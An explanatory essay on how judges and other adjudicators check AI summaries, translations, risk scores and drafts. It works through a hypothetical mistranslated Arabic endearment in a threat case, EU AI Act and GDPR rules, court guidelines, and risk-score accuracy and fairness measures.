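# Human oversight of AI-assisted legal decisions that turn on conduct, intent and cultural context

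## Where AI enters legal decisions, and what the adjudicator must decide

An adjudicator is a person with legal power to decide a case, such as a judge, a tribunal member, an arbitrator or an asylum officer. Adjudicators have always worked from material that other people prepared, such as an interpreter's translation, a clerk's memo or a lawyer's account of the precedents. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now produce some of that material. An AI-assisted decision is one that an adjudicator makes after seeing an AI system's summary, research, score, recommendation or draft. The adjudicator still signs the decision and is responsible for it, and so has to check the system's output before relying on it.

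How hard the checking is depends on what the case turns on. An adjudicator can check whether an appeal met the deadline by comparing two dates. But many cases turn on what a person did, what they meant by it, and what it meant in the community where they did it. An alleged threat can consist of a few words whose meaning depends on who said them to whom. A summary of such a case file can be accurate in nearly every line and still mislead the adjudicator.

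*JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025), a comparison of courts in Brazil, China and the United States, divides the software into predictive and generative AI. Predictive AI uses patterns in past cases to estimate what will happen in new ones. Generative AI in courts is usually a language model, which writes by predicting text from patterns in large amounts of writing. The same method produces good summaries and, occasionally, hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact, such as an invented case or quotation.

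### From the first document to the final draft

Translation and transcription usually come first. An interpreter or a machine turns a recorded call, or a message in another language, into text the adjudicator can read, and every later step works from that text. If the translation is wrong, a faithful summary of it will be wrong too.

The next use of AI is summarising the case. *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings*, Wu's spring 2026 report in the Washington Post, describes how Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, prepares for a hearing. He feeds the court filings into an AI tool, which returns a timeline and each side's claims. The timeline alone would take his clerks between half an hour and an hour. Rodriguez also said that in a hypothetical age discrimination case, he would start by uploading all the evidence and asking the tool to identify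 any statements that appear discriminatory. This would delegate a judgement about what words mean as well as a search, and the judge may never look at a remark that the tool did not flag.

In legal research, the adjudicator wants to know which statutes and precedents govern the case. Samantha Jessner, a Los Angeles judge who is testing a tool from the start-up Learned Hand, told Wu that she asks it for the controlling authorities in California on a subject and then asks narrower questions. Most legal tools link to the cases they cite, so a judge can read them. Chinese courts have gone further with their Same Type Case Reference system, which Ferrari and colleagues describe as relying on software to find and analyse similar past cases and to draft judgments.

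Risk scoring is a form of predictive AI. A risk score is a number or category estimating how likely a person is to do something later, such as reoffend or miss court. American courts had early trouble with these tools, and Ferrari and colleagues give this as one reason the courts have been cautious about AI since. Brazil's rules forbid courts from using AI to predict reoffending from personality traits. Some predictive systems also use the pattern of earlier sentences or rulings to recommend what to do in the case at hand.

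Drafting should come last. Rodriguez, Jessner and Christopher Patterson, a chief judge in Florida, told Wu that they decide first and only then have the tool write a first draft, which they edit. AI drafting has gone wrong elsewhere, and in 2025 two federal judges had to correct rulings that cited nonexistent cases.

### How many judges use it

The best figures for the American federal courts come from Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, a Northwestern University survey. In December 2025 they emailed a questionnaire to a random sample of 502 of 1,738 bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges, and 112 replied. More than 60% of respondents had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their judicial work. 22.4% used one weekly or daily, and 38.4% had never used any.

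Of the 110 judges, 30.0% said they used AI for legal research, the most common use, and 15.5% for reviewing documents. Only 4.5% said they used it to inform decisions. Two judges used it to draft documents filed in cases, and two said they used it to make decisions.

Staff use AI somewhat more than judges do. 39.8% of judges reported that other people in their chambers use it for legal research, and one judge said they also use it for translation. Several judges did not know what their staff were doing with AI. About a quarter (24.1%) had no official policy on its use, and 45.5% said that court administrators had given them no AI training.

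These numbers are uncertain. Fewer than one in four judges replied, and those with strong views for or against AI may have been more likely to do so. With 112 replies, the headline figure has a margin of sampling error of about nine percentage points either way. Only six appeals judges took part. The answers are also slightly inconsistent, since fifteen judges who said they do not use AI in their work had just reported using one of the listed tools. Rodriguez, the Texas judge, is a co-author. Still, it seems safe to say that by the end of 2025 most of the judges who replied had tried AI and roughly a fifth used it routinely.

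The 4.5% figure for informing decisions is the least reliable. A judge who reads an AI-generated timeline before a hearing would probably tick "review documents", even though the timeline may determine which events the judge thinks are important.

### Conduct, intent and cultural context

Conduct is what a person did, such as sending a particular message to a particular number on a particular day. Phone records and timestamps can often prove this, and software is good at putting them in order.

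Intent is the state of mind that the law requires for liability, and lawyers divide it into levels. The U.S. Supreme Court set out the levels for threats in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023). Between 2014 and 2016, Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, opening a new account each time she blocked him. Some messages were banal, and some told her to die. A Colorado jury convicted him under a test that required only that a reasonable person would have found the messages threatening. A state appeals court upheld the conviction, but the Supreme Court vacated that judgment because the prosecution had not had to show that Counterman had any awareness that his messages could be understood as threats.

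The Court's ladder runs as follows:

- **Purpose:** the speaker wants others to take his words as a threat.
- **Knowledge:** he is practically certain that they will.
- **Recklessness:** he is aware that others could regard his words as threatening violence, and he sends them anyway. More generally, a reckless person is aware of a serious risk and goes ahead without justification.
- **Negligence:** he is unaware of the risk but should have seen it.

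The U.S. Supreme Court held that the First Amendment's protection of free speech requires a state to prove at least recklessness before punishing someone for a threat, so negligence is not enough. Justice Sonia Sotomayor thought recklessness was too low a standard for threat prosecutions in general, because threatening someone is by common sense an intentional act. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, dissenting, would have kept the reasonable-person test. The required mental state also depends on the charge. For incitement to disorder, the Court requires intent, which it presumes to mean purpose or knowledge. An adjudicator therefore has to know which mental state the law in question requires before asking whether the evidence establishes it.

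The majority opinion notes in passing that direct evidence of a state of mind is usually absent and that the state has to build its case on inference. The adjudicator reasons from circumstances, such as what the speaker had said before, what he knew about the listener, how she had reacted and what he did next. Counterman, for example, kept opening new accounts to get around blocks. That gave him every reason to know that his messages were unwelcome, but it does not by itself show that he knew they were frightening. An AI system has no better access to the mind than a judge has, so when an AI summary labels a message "threatening", that label is also an inference, often drawn from the text alone.

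Cultural context is the language, customs and social expectations that give an act or statement its meaning for the people involved. *Terms of Endearment in American English and Syrian Arabic Family Discourse* (Khalil and Larina, 2022) compared family scenes from an American and a Syrian television drama. The American couples called each other "baby" or "honey" both in company and alone. The Syrian couples kept their endearments for private moments, and in front of others a husband would address his wife as the mother of their child ("Em Basem"). Scripted drama is weak evidence of how real families talk, but it does show why a list of words and their meanings is not enough, because a phrase that is ordinary between two people alone may be improper or pointed in front of a third.

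An adjudicator in a threat case needs cultural context to decide what the message conveyed and what the sender must have realised, although no criminal code lists that context as a separate element of making a threat.

### A message that may or may not be a threat

In this invented case, prosecutors in an American state charge a man with threatening his former partner. Their evidence is three messages in Levantine Arabic, the group of dialects spoken in Syria, Lebanon, Jordan and the Palestinian territories. The first two messages are angry, and their machine translations are correct. The third contains an endearment that literally means "may you bury me", which the machine translation reversed into "I will bury you". An AI summary of the English text lists it as a death threat, and the adjudicator reads that summary first.

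Esposito's *Ya'aburnee*, a column on untranslatable words, describes the phrase as a common expression of parental or romantic love, in which the speaker hopes to die first so as not to live without the other person. Mothers use it most, when speaking to their children. In *An Arabic Term of Endearment*, a segment from the language programme A Way with Words, a caller with Lebanese in-laws explains it as a blessing of long life and says her husband sometimes uses it with her. *To'obrone*, a page on the student site of a Beirut university, says the phrase is very common among family and close friends in the Levant but sounds gruesome when translated literally. Even a correct word-for-word translation would therefore not have fully protected the man, because an English-speaking judge who reads "may you bury me" in a file about threats might well find it sinister.

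Machine translation has made errors of this kind before. Saadany, Tantawy and Orăsan (2024), in *Cyber Risks of Machine Translation Critical Errors*, ran about 20,000 Arabic tweets, gathered for research on depression, through Google Translate and looked for dangerous mistakes. Google Translate consistently translated one phrase that means "I want to die and be released" as "I want to die and kill you". In other tweets it changed who was doing the action, so that a writer's own loss of appetite became somebody else's. The researchers collected about 800 critical errors, but this doesn't show how often such errors occur, because they searched for suspicious cases. They also observed that the bad translations were fluent. This matters more for a court, because a reader without Arabic sees a normal English sentence and has no reason to question it.

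Newer systems do better. Jon, Bondok and Bojar (2026), in *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation*, tested language models on 16 varieties of Arabic, including Syrian and Lebanese, and found that most could translate dialect into high-quality English, though translating English into dialect was much harder. They caution that the models may have seen the test sentences in training. Idioms are still difficult. In *Beyond Understanding* (2025), models did 10.28% worse on Egyptian idioms than on proverbs in standard Arabic. *LQM* (2026), a classification of translation errors, still records a recent model getting pronouns wrong when translating dialect into English. The reversal in the invented case is therefore possible but not typical. This makes checking harder, because the reviewer may have read fifty sound translations before reaching the bad one.

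Correcting the translation changes how the charge looks but does not end it. In American law, whether a statement is a threat depends on "what the statement conveys" to the person who receives it. The adjudicator therefore has to find out how the former partner read the third message. If she speaks Levantine Arabic, she probably recognised the phrase. If she used a translation app, she may have read "I will bury you" and feared for her life, although the man had written no such thing. The U.S. Supreme Court distinguishes knowing what a message contains from knowing that it is threatening. In its example, someone who delivers a sealed envelope without knowing that the letter inside is threatening is not liable. The man is in much the same position if someone else's software turned his endearment into a threat, unless there is evidence that he foresaw the mistranslation.

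The two angry messages complicate this. An endearment sent after them by a man she has left, or who has left her, could be a plea to come back or sarcasm. In *Terms of endearment and anger in Levantine Arabic*, a 2014 chapter based on hundreds of hours of television series, Mohammad treats affection and anger under a single type of wish formula. The grammar of a wish therefore does not by itself show that the speaker is being kind. The adjudicator would want to know how these two people used the phrase when they were together, and whether he had ever said it bitterly.

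The two angry messages may also be threats in their own right. For each, the adjudicator must ask what it conveyed to her, and whether he knew she could take it as a threat of violence and sent it anyway. Both were translated accurately, so finding the mistake in the third message doesn't help answer these questions.

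## What the law requires of the person who checks

Whether the law requires an adjudicator to check AI output depends on where the court sits. In the European Union, the AI Act will require human oversight of many AI systems used in courts from 2 December 2027, and data protection law already restricts fully automated decisions. Judges in Quebec, England and the American federal courts work under guidance instead of a statute. Behind all of this is an older rule that a person appointed by law to make a decision may not delegate it.

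On 22 April 2026, Judge Martin Sheehan of the Quebec Superior Court applied the older rule to AI when he annulled an arbitrator's award in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (2026). According to The Tribune's opinion article *AI's use in legal decisions poses major risks*, the award rested on precedents that did not exist and that a language model had probably invented. Sheehan held that an arbitrator could not delegate his authority to a third party, much less to a language model. An adjudicator who signs without checking can therefore have the whole decision annulled. Invented precedents are easy to prove, but a judge who adopted a machine's wrong reading of a message would leave much less evidence.

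### Which court systems the AI Act covers

The AI Act divides responsibility between the provider, usually the company that develops a system, and the deployer, the body that uses it under its own authority, such as a court administration. The Act's oversight duties apply to high-risk systems, and Annex III lists the uses that make a system high-risk.

Point 8(a), in the text that SpringLex reproduces, covers systems meant to help judges research and interpret the facts and the law and apply the law to a particular case. It also covers similar uses in arbitration and other alternatives to court. Point 7(c), in Statewatch's *Annex I*, covers the examination of asylum, visa and residence applications, including assessments of whether evidence is reliable. A tool that rates an asylum seeker's documents is therefore on the list, although the officer who uses it is not a judge.

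The legislators explained the justice entry in a recital, an introductory note that guides interpretation but imposes no duty of its own. According to the text on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 61* page, AI may support a judge's decision-making power but should not replace it, and final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity". The recital excludes purely administrative work, such as removing names from judgments before publication.

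A provider can escape the high-risk class if its system poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence the outcome. The European Commission's *Article 6* page lists four ways to qualify:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review.
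- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

A listed system that profiles people, which means evaluating personal traits such as behaviour or reliability by automated means, never qualifies for exemption from the high-risk class. This rules out most tools that produce risk scores. Adding a human reviewer does not exempt a system either. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) argues that human involvement cannot change what a system is for. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so that oversight cannot also be grounds for exempting them.

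The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* page gives examples of tools that are and aren't high-risk. A tool that analyses the facts and drafts the reasoning of a judgment is high-risk, as is one that selects precedents by analysing the facts and then suggests how they apply. Speech-to-text software is not high-risk, nor is a tool that builds a chronology from the evidence without evaluating it. By that standard, the timelines that the Texas judge Xavier Rodriguez has AI prepare before hearings would probably not be a high-risk use if he sat in the EU. His idea of asking the tool to find statements that appear discriminatory probably would be, because finding them requires interpreting them.

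Suppose a criminal court in the EU heard the invented case of the three messages and the mistranslated endearment. Listing the third message as a death threat interprets a disputed fact, so a system built to produce such summaries for judges would very likely be high-risk. The translation is harder to classify because it resembles transcription, which the Commission does not treat as high-risk, even though it accepts that errors may affect fundamental rights. If one product translates and summarises, the Commission would assess it as a single system. If the court buys the translator separately, the Act may not require anyone to oversee it, even though it made the mistake.

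Courts do not have to comply yet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) says that an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, moved the start of the Annex III duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that systems already on the market by then are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A court could therefore buy a summarising tool in 2027 and use it for more than two years before the oversight rules applied to it. The Commission's examples are also provisional, because they come from non-binding draft guidelines. European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* gave the end of 2026 as the date for the final version.

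### What counts as oversight

Article 14 is mainly a rule for providers, who must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists five abilities that the system must give the overseer, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. For the summary of the three messages they would mean the following:

- **Understanding the system's capacities and limits, and monitoring it for faults.** The adjudicator would need to know that the summary works from a machine translation, and that idioms are a weak point.
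- **Staying aware of automation bias**, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Fifty sound translations are no guarantee of the next one.
- **Interpreting the output correctly.** "Death threat" is an inference from an English text. It is not a finding about what the man wrote.
- **Disregarding, overriding or reversing the output**, or deciding not to use the system at all. An override is a human decision that departs from what the AI system recommended.
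- **Intervening or stopping the system.** This matters more for a system that is still running than for a summary already in the file.

Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A judge has the authority but may not be competent to assess a translation from Levantine Arabic, so it is doubtful that a judge can carry out the oversight duty alone. The Act nevertheless requires two people only for remote biometric identification systems, and even there it allows exceptions.

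These articles require the provider to make checking possible and the deployer to appoint someone able to do it, but neither specifies how much checking a particular decision needs. A judge could have all five abilities and use none of them when busy.

### A chatbot that the judge opens privately

Whether a chatbot is high-risk under the Act depends on the purpose that its provider gives it in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, if a provider presents a chatbot as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses are part of its purpose and the chatbot is high-risk. Forbidding such uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's marketing promotes them. A general chatbot that a judge opens on a personal phone could therefore be high-risk, even though nobody built it for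 courts.

If the provider has excluded court work clearly and everywhere, responsibility may pass to the user, because a deployer who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's obligations. It is unsettled whether a judge does that by pasting one witness statement into a chatbot, and the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on the point. It is also unclear whether the deployer would be the judge or the court administration. The Act's exemption for personal, non-professional use plainly does not cover deciding a case, but the court administration may not know that the judge is using the tool. The Act may well formally cover a general chatbot that no one has been assigned to oversee. Guidance addressed to judges themselves is more likely to make a difference here.

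### When a score is already the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

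The word "solely" does not put every decision with a human signature outside Article 22. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on this point in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21) on 7 December 2023. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied an estimate of how likely that person was to repay. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, there would be a gap in legal protection, because the lender could not explain the score and the agency, which could, would not be bound by Article 22.

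The ruling matters to adjudicators because the judges looked at how people used the score and gave little weight to who formally made the final decision. The Court did not define "strongly". The case concerned a private loan, so applying it to public decisions is an inference, though Article 22 is not limited to contracts. An asylum authority would be at risk under Article 22 if its officers refused nearly everyone with a low credibility score, but probably not if they read the file, interviewed the applicant and used the score only to choose questions.

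Criminal courts generally come under the Law Enforcement Directive, because the GDPR does not cover the processing of personal data by competent authorities to investigate or prosecute crimes or carry out criminal penalties. Article 11 of the directive also bars solely automated decisions that harm a person, unless the law authorises them and guarantees at least the right to human intervention. Civil, family and administrative courts come under the GDPR, but data protection authorities may not supervise them when they act in a judicial capacity.

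The man in the invented case could not rely on Article 22 because he faces a criminal charge. If his former partner asked a family court for a protection order over the same messages, the GDPR would apply. Even so, a summary that the judge reads alongside the messages is very different from a score that decides the case.

### What courts tell their own judges

The chief justices of Quebec's courts signed the Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* on 31 August 2026. According to CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026), the guidelines had become more urgent after the newspaper La Presse reported in March on a judgment that cited non-existent case law. The guidelines prohibit judges from using AI for legal reasoning, analysing facts, assessing evidence and credibility,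 deciding the outcome or writing the analytical reasons. Under strict conditions, judges may use it to compile a chronology of facts they have already identified, to produce a purely descriptive summary of testimony or a document, or to find a passage in a specified document. They must then verify everything at the source.

It is unclear how binding the ban is. The chief justices call the guidelines recommendations and list the excluded tasks as "not recommended", but one clause says AI must not be used to interpret disputed facts, assess credibility or formulate reasons. The ban may also be temporary. *Quebec Superior Court launches AI pilot project* (Millán, 2025) described a trial in which judges could use AI for research, translation and draft judgments. According to the Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026), 22 volunteers took part between December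 2025 and March 2026. The Court of Québec's *Judges' Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* notice presents the guidelines as needed particularly while the courts have no secure, authorised tool of their own. Such a tool would remove that reason for the ban, but the preamble also describes judging as an exclusively human act, which better software would not change.

A Quebec judge could ask for a summary of who wrote each of the three messages and when. The summary could not use the label "death threat", because that interprets a disputed fact. But a strictly descriptive summary could still report, falsely, that the man wrote "I will bury you". The judge would catch this error only by returning to the source, and a judge who reads no Arabic would need an interpreter to do that. The guidelines address only judges, so they would not stop the prosecution from filing a machine translation.

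UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, launched guidelines for the use of AI in courts in London on 4 December 2025. They contain 15 principles, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals* (2025). *UNESCO Sets Guidelines for AI Use in Courts*, a summary by the law firm Marval, says that AI should support legal reasoning without replacing it, and that courts should neither delegate judicial functions to AI nor let it decisively influence their decisions. CADE's *UNESCO issues global guidelines on the use of artificial intelligence in courts* calls the guidelines a reference point for national and local rules, so they do not bind judges directly.

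The idea of decisive influence resembles the test in SCHUFA and addresses the main concern in the invented case. If the false death threat persuaded the judge that the two angry messages were also threats, the AI would have shaped the outcome, perhaps without the judge noticing, even though the judge wrote every word of the decision.

The guidance for England and Wales permits more and relies on the judge's responsibility. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) lists summarising as a potentially useful task, provided the judge takes care over accuracy. It advises against legal analysis with public chatbots and against using AI for research that turns up new information the judge cannot verify. Judges are personally responsible for whatever is produced in their name and "must always read the underlying documents". The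 guidance also applies to clerks and other support staff, and judges should discuss any use of AI with those who work for them.

An English judge could therefore read the AI summary of the three messages but would also have to read the messages themselves. This duty is definite enough that a judge can tell whether he has met it. But it helps only if he treats the Arabic original, not the English text in the file, as the underlying document.

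American judges have less guidance. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts sent the federal courts interim guidance on 31 July 2025, which it describes as general, non-technical suggestions and which FedScoop reports allows the use of AI. In MLex's *How 3 Courts Are Approaching AI Adoption*, Rodriguez said the federal judiciary was working "on an ad hoc basis", with each of its 94 districts running its own computer department. New York's state courts have gone further, with a policy that all their judges and employees must follow and that limits which models they may use, according to Law360's *NY State Courts Release AI Rules For Judges, Staff*. The adjudicator in the invented case sits in a state court, so the requirements would depend on whether that state has such a policy.

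Rodriguez also helped write *Navigating AI in the Judiciary* (Dixon, Goddard and colleagues, 2025), a set of voluntary guidelines. An adapted version, Texas Bar Practice's *Responsible AI Use for Judges*, describes human verification of all AI output as essential for every judicial use. Under that standard, the adjudicator would have to verify the AI translation as well as the AI summary.

### Forbidding the task or permitting it with checks

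The main advantage of banning AI from particular tasks is that a judge can apply the ban before starting, without having to work out afterwards how far an output swayed her. A check comes after she has seen the output, and correcting the translation may not remove her first impression that the man makes death threats. The Quebec courts seem to have this in mind. Their optional checklist covers whether the judge formed an analysis before consulting the tool and kept a record of it. They also warn that full verification can cancel out the time that AI saves.

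A policy of permitting AI use with checking also fails when people skip the check. *Guardrails First* (Murph, 2026) describes how two federal judges admitted in October 2025 that their staff had used AI to draft orders that misidentified people and misquoted state law. Both judges said the drafts had not gone through their chambers' usual review.

Supporters of allowing AI use can reply that tasks are harder to separate than the bans imply. The Quebec courts distinguish descriptive selection, which reports what someone said or wrote, from normative selection, which determines what is relevant or credible. But a one-page summary of a 300-page file has to leave things out, and leaving out the couple's earlier use of an endearment in effect treats it as irrelevant. A ban may also lead judges to hide their AI use, since many, including most of those in the Northwestern survey, have already tried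 it.

A ban can also block useful checks. The Commission gives the example of a tool that compares a judge's finished draft with the case file and lists factual questions the draft has not addressed. The Commission would exempt this tool from the high-risk rules, provided that it does not suggest answers or assess credibility. In the invented case, such a tool might have listed the question of how the former partner understood the third message. A Quebec judge who used it would depart from the guidelines, which advise against giving draft judgments to any AI tool.

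On balance, the case for a ban is strongest where the judge has nothing firm to check the output against. A judge can look up a precedent or a date, but no document records what a man meant by an endearment. Permitting AI makes more sense for tasks where the source settles the question. Quebec draws roughly this distinction, and the English duty to read the documents has a similar effect. The justification for Quebec's rule would stay valid longer if it rested on this distinction rather than on claims about what AI cannot understand, because the tools keep improving.

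The Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ) combines the two approaches. Its *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025) allow judges to use AI for preparatory work, but judges should not delegate legal reasoning or the assessment of evidence, and should thoroughly review every output they use. AI output never binds them, and they need not give special reasons for departing from it. A judge who had to explain every override might find it easier to agree. Where a person's liberty is at stake, CEPEJ limits AI to technical support. If the man could go to prison, a summary that calls a message a death threat goes well beyond technical support.

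### Telling the parties

The man in the invented case is the person most likely to spot the reversed endearment, because he wrote it. But he may never see the summary, and his lawyer may assume that a human interpreter produced the English text. Rules on disclosure vary even more than rules on checking.

CEPEJ goes furthest, wanting courts to document clearly any use of generative AI in judicial decision-making and giving the parties a right to know which elements of a decision had AI assistance. By contrast, English judges are not generally obliged to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment, and they extend this to AI as long as the judge follows the guidance. This is consistent with older practice, since judges do not normally list a clerk's memos either.

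Quebec's guidelines do not require judges to tell the parties that AI was used. Under the optional checklist, judges only consider whether disclosing the use of AI would damage public confidence. The Quebec courts do advise judges not to use AI to find outside information that could affect the decision unless the parties have had a chance to debate it.

Under Article 26(11) of the AI Act, deployers that use an Annex III system to make or help make decisions about people will have to inform them. For law enforcement uses, the information rules of the Law Enforcement Directive apply instead. Article 86 adds a right to an explanation. If a decision affects a person legally or in a similarly significant way, and the person considers that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful account of the AI system's role and the main elements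 of the decision. For example, if an officer refused an asylum seeker's claim after a tool had rated her documents unreliable, she could ask what part the rating played.

EU or national law may restrict this right, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. A claim would also be hard to make before December 2027. Article 86 is outside the chapter that the Digital Omnibus postponed, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rule for classifying Annex III systems as high-risk does not apply until then.

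A duty to disclose everything would intrude on judges' legitimate interest in keeping their deliberations secret, and reporting every spelling correction would make the important information harder to find. A general notice that the court used AI would not help the accused man much, because he needs to know that a machine translated the third message and that the summary relied on that translation. American defendants have faced a related problem with risk scores whose workings they could not inspect, as in *State v. Loomis*. The remedy in the invented case is simpler, because a lawyer who knows that the English text is a machine translation can ask for an interpreter before the hearing.

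## What risk scores measure and what they leave out

In a 2019 survey, close to two-thirds of American jurisdictions used a tool to estimate whether people released before trial would return to court and avoid arrest, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Pretrial Assessment Research Summary* (2023). Some judges also see risk scores at sentencing, and some parole boards use them. An adjudicator can check a summary against the documents, but no document shows whether a prediction about one person is right. She therefore needs to know what event the score predicts and how often such predictions are wrong.

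### Recorded facts, unrecorded facts and noise

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk assessment in criminal courts, divides the information in a case into three parts. X is the recorded information the tool can use, such as age, charges and criminal history. U is information available to the judge but not to the tool, such as remorse or a gang tattoo. ε is noise, which sways the judge's estimate but reveals little about what the defendant will do, such as the defendant's demeanour or the judge's tiredness. The tool's prediction is a function of X alone, f(X), and the judge's is a function of all three, g(X, U, ε).

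Most risk tools in use are simple, older statistical formulas, and machine learning is rare. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a well-known American pretrial tool, scores nine factors, with weights that seem to come from a standard regression rounded to whole numbers. It always gives the same record the same score, whereas judges are less consistent and may use less information than they think. In one bail experiment that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, a two-factor rule best matched the decisions of about three-quarters of the participants.

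In the invented case of the three messages, X would include the man's age, his record and the charge of threatening his former partner. U would include how the couple used the Arabic endearment when they were together. Many tools count the current charge, so if prosecutors charged the man partly because of the mistranslated endearment, the translation error also affects X. It may raise his score, and the adjudicator would not see the error on the score sheet.

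### Why a perfect score would not settle guilt

A risk score estimates how likely a future event is. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this event Y, and it is usually a missed court date, a new arrest or a new conviction. But intent and blame concern a past act. Even if a perfect tool let the adjudicator know for certain that the man would threaten someone next year, she still wouldn't know what he meant by the third message, or whether he realised that his former partner could take the two angry ones as threats of violence. A man who did threaten his former partner may also be very unlikely to do it again, and his low score would be no reason to acquit him.

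Risk scores fit bail decisions best, because the judge is deciding where the defendant will wait for trial, and that depends largely on what he would do if released. At sentencing, the risk of another offence matters, but so does the punishment the person deserves for this one. The score has no proper role at trial, where the question is guilt, although a judge who saw "high risk of violence" at the bail hearing may find it hard to forget if she later has to decide what the defendant intended.

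### AUC, calibration and thresholds

The simplest measure of a tool is its accuracy, the share of its predictions that are right. This can be very misleading. If fewer than 5% of people reoffend, a tool that predicts that nobody will reoffend is right more than 95% of the time but useless.

Researchers usually report a risk tool's AUC, or "area under the curve". R Street Institute's *Tools for Safe and Smart Bail System Changes* describes this as the chance that the tool gave a higher score to a released defendant who missed court or was arrested again than to one who did neither. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that studies of six pretrial tools found AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73. A tool with an AUC of 0.70 puts such a pair in the wrong order about three times in ten. For tools used at sentencing, the range was 0.57 to 0.75 in studies with more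 than 500 people. Most of these tools are clearly better than chance, but a judge should expect them to be wrong often.

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Calibration measures whether the percentages are right, so about one in ten of the people whom a tool puts at 10% risk should go on to reoffend. A tool can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If it gave every defendant the average risk, it would be perfectly calibrated but could not tell any two of them apart. If it ranked people well but doubled every percentage, its AUC would not change, but judges would think everyone twice as likely to reoffend as they were. Very few validation studies report calibration, which is a serious gap because a judge deciding one case has no use for a ranking unless she also knows what the number stands for.

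Many score reports use a category such as "high risk", so someone has to choose the threshold where it begins. Lowering the threshold wrongly flags more people who would not have reoffended, while raising it misses more people who will. The choice is a value judgement because statistics cannot settle which mistake is worse, and someone other than the judge has usually made it before the case arrives. The percentage behind the label also matters. If "high risk" begins at 35%, about two in three of the people just above the threshold will not reoffend.

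### Why rearrest is a poor stand-in for reoffending

To test a tool, researchers need to know who reoffended, and no court or police force has a complete list. Most studies count new arrests or convictions instead. The police never learn of many crimes, and the number they do learn of depends partly on the local force's funding and staffing. Two people who do the same thing in different neighbourhoods can therefore appear differently in the data, one as a reoffender and the other as a success. The predictions of a tool built on such data partly reflect where the police make arrests, as well as what people do.

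Arrests can also be mistaken. If the man in the invented case had been on release for an earlier matter when the police arrested him over the messages, a study would count him as a reoffender, even if a court later found that he had threatened nobody. The study would also count the tool's prediction of another arrest as correct.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi trust studies that measure missed court dates or parole breaches more, because these records depend less on policing. But the records cover only conduct, so a man who missed court because he fled the state may look the same in the data as one who mixed up the date.

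### Why a tool cannot be fair in every sense

Suppose a tool scores two groups of 1,000 people. In group A 500 people will reoffend, and in group B 200 will. In both groups the tool flags 70% of the reoffenders, and 70% of the people it flags go on to reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 350 | 140 |
| Everyone flagged | 500 | 200 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 150 | 60 |
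| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 800 |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 30% | 7.5% |

A judge can read a flag the same way for both groups, since seven in ten flagged people in each group will reoffend. But among people who would not reoffend, those in group A are four times as likely to be flagged as those in group B.

The difference comes from the base rate, the share of each group that reoffends. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general formula:

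FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders the tool flags. The base rate is p, PPV is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and FNR is the share of reoffenders the tool misses. In the example, PPV is 0.7 and FNR is 0.3 for both groups, so the product of the second and third terms is 0.3. The first term is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B, so their false positive rates are 30% and 7.5%.

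The court could try to even this out by lowering the threshold for group B until the tool wrongly flags 30% of non-reoffenders there too, or 240 people. Even if the new threshold caught all 200 of the group's reoffenders, only about 45% of the 440 people flagged would reoffend. A judge who treated all flagged people alike would then be too harsh on group B. Raising the threshold for group A instead would reduce the wrong flags there, but the tool would miss more of that group's reoffenders.

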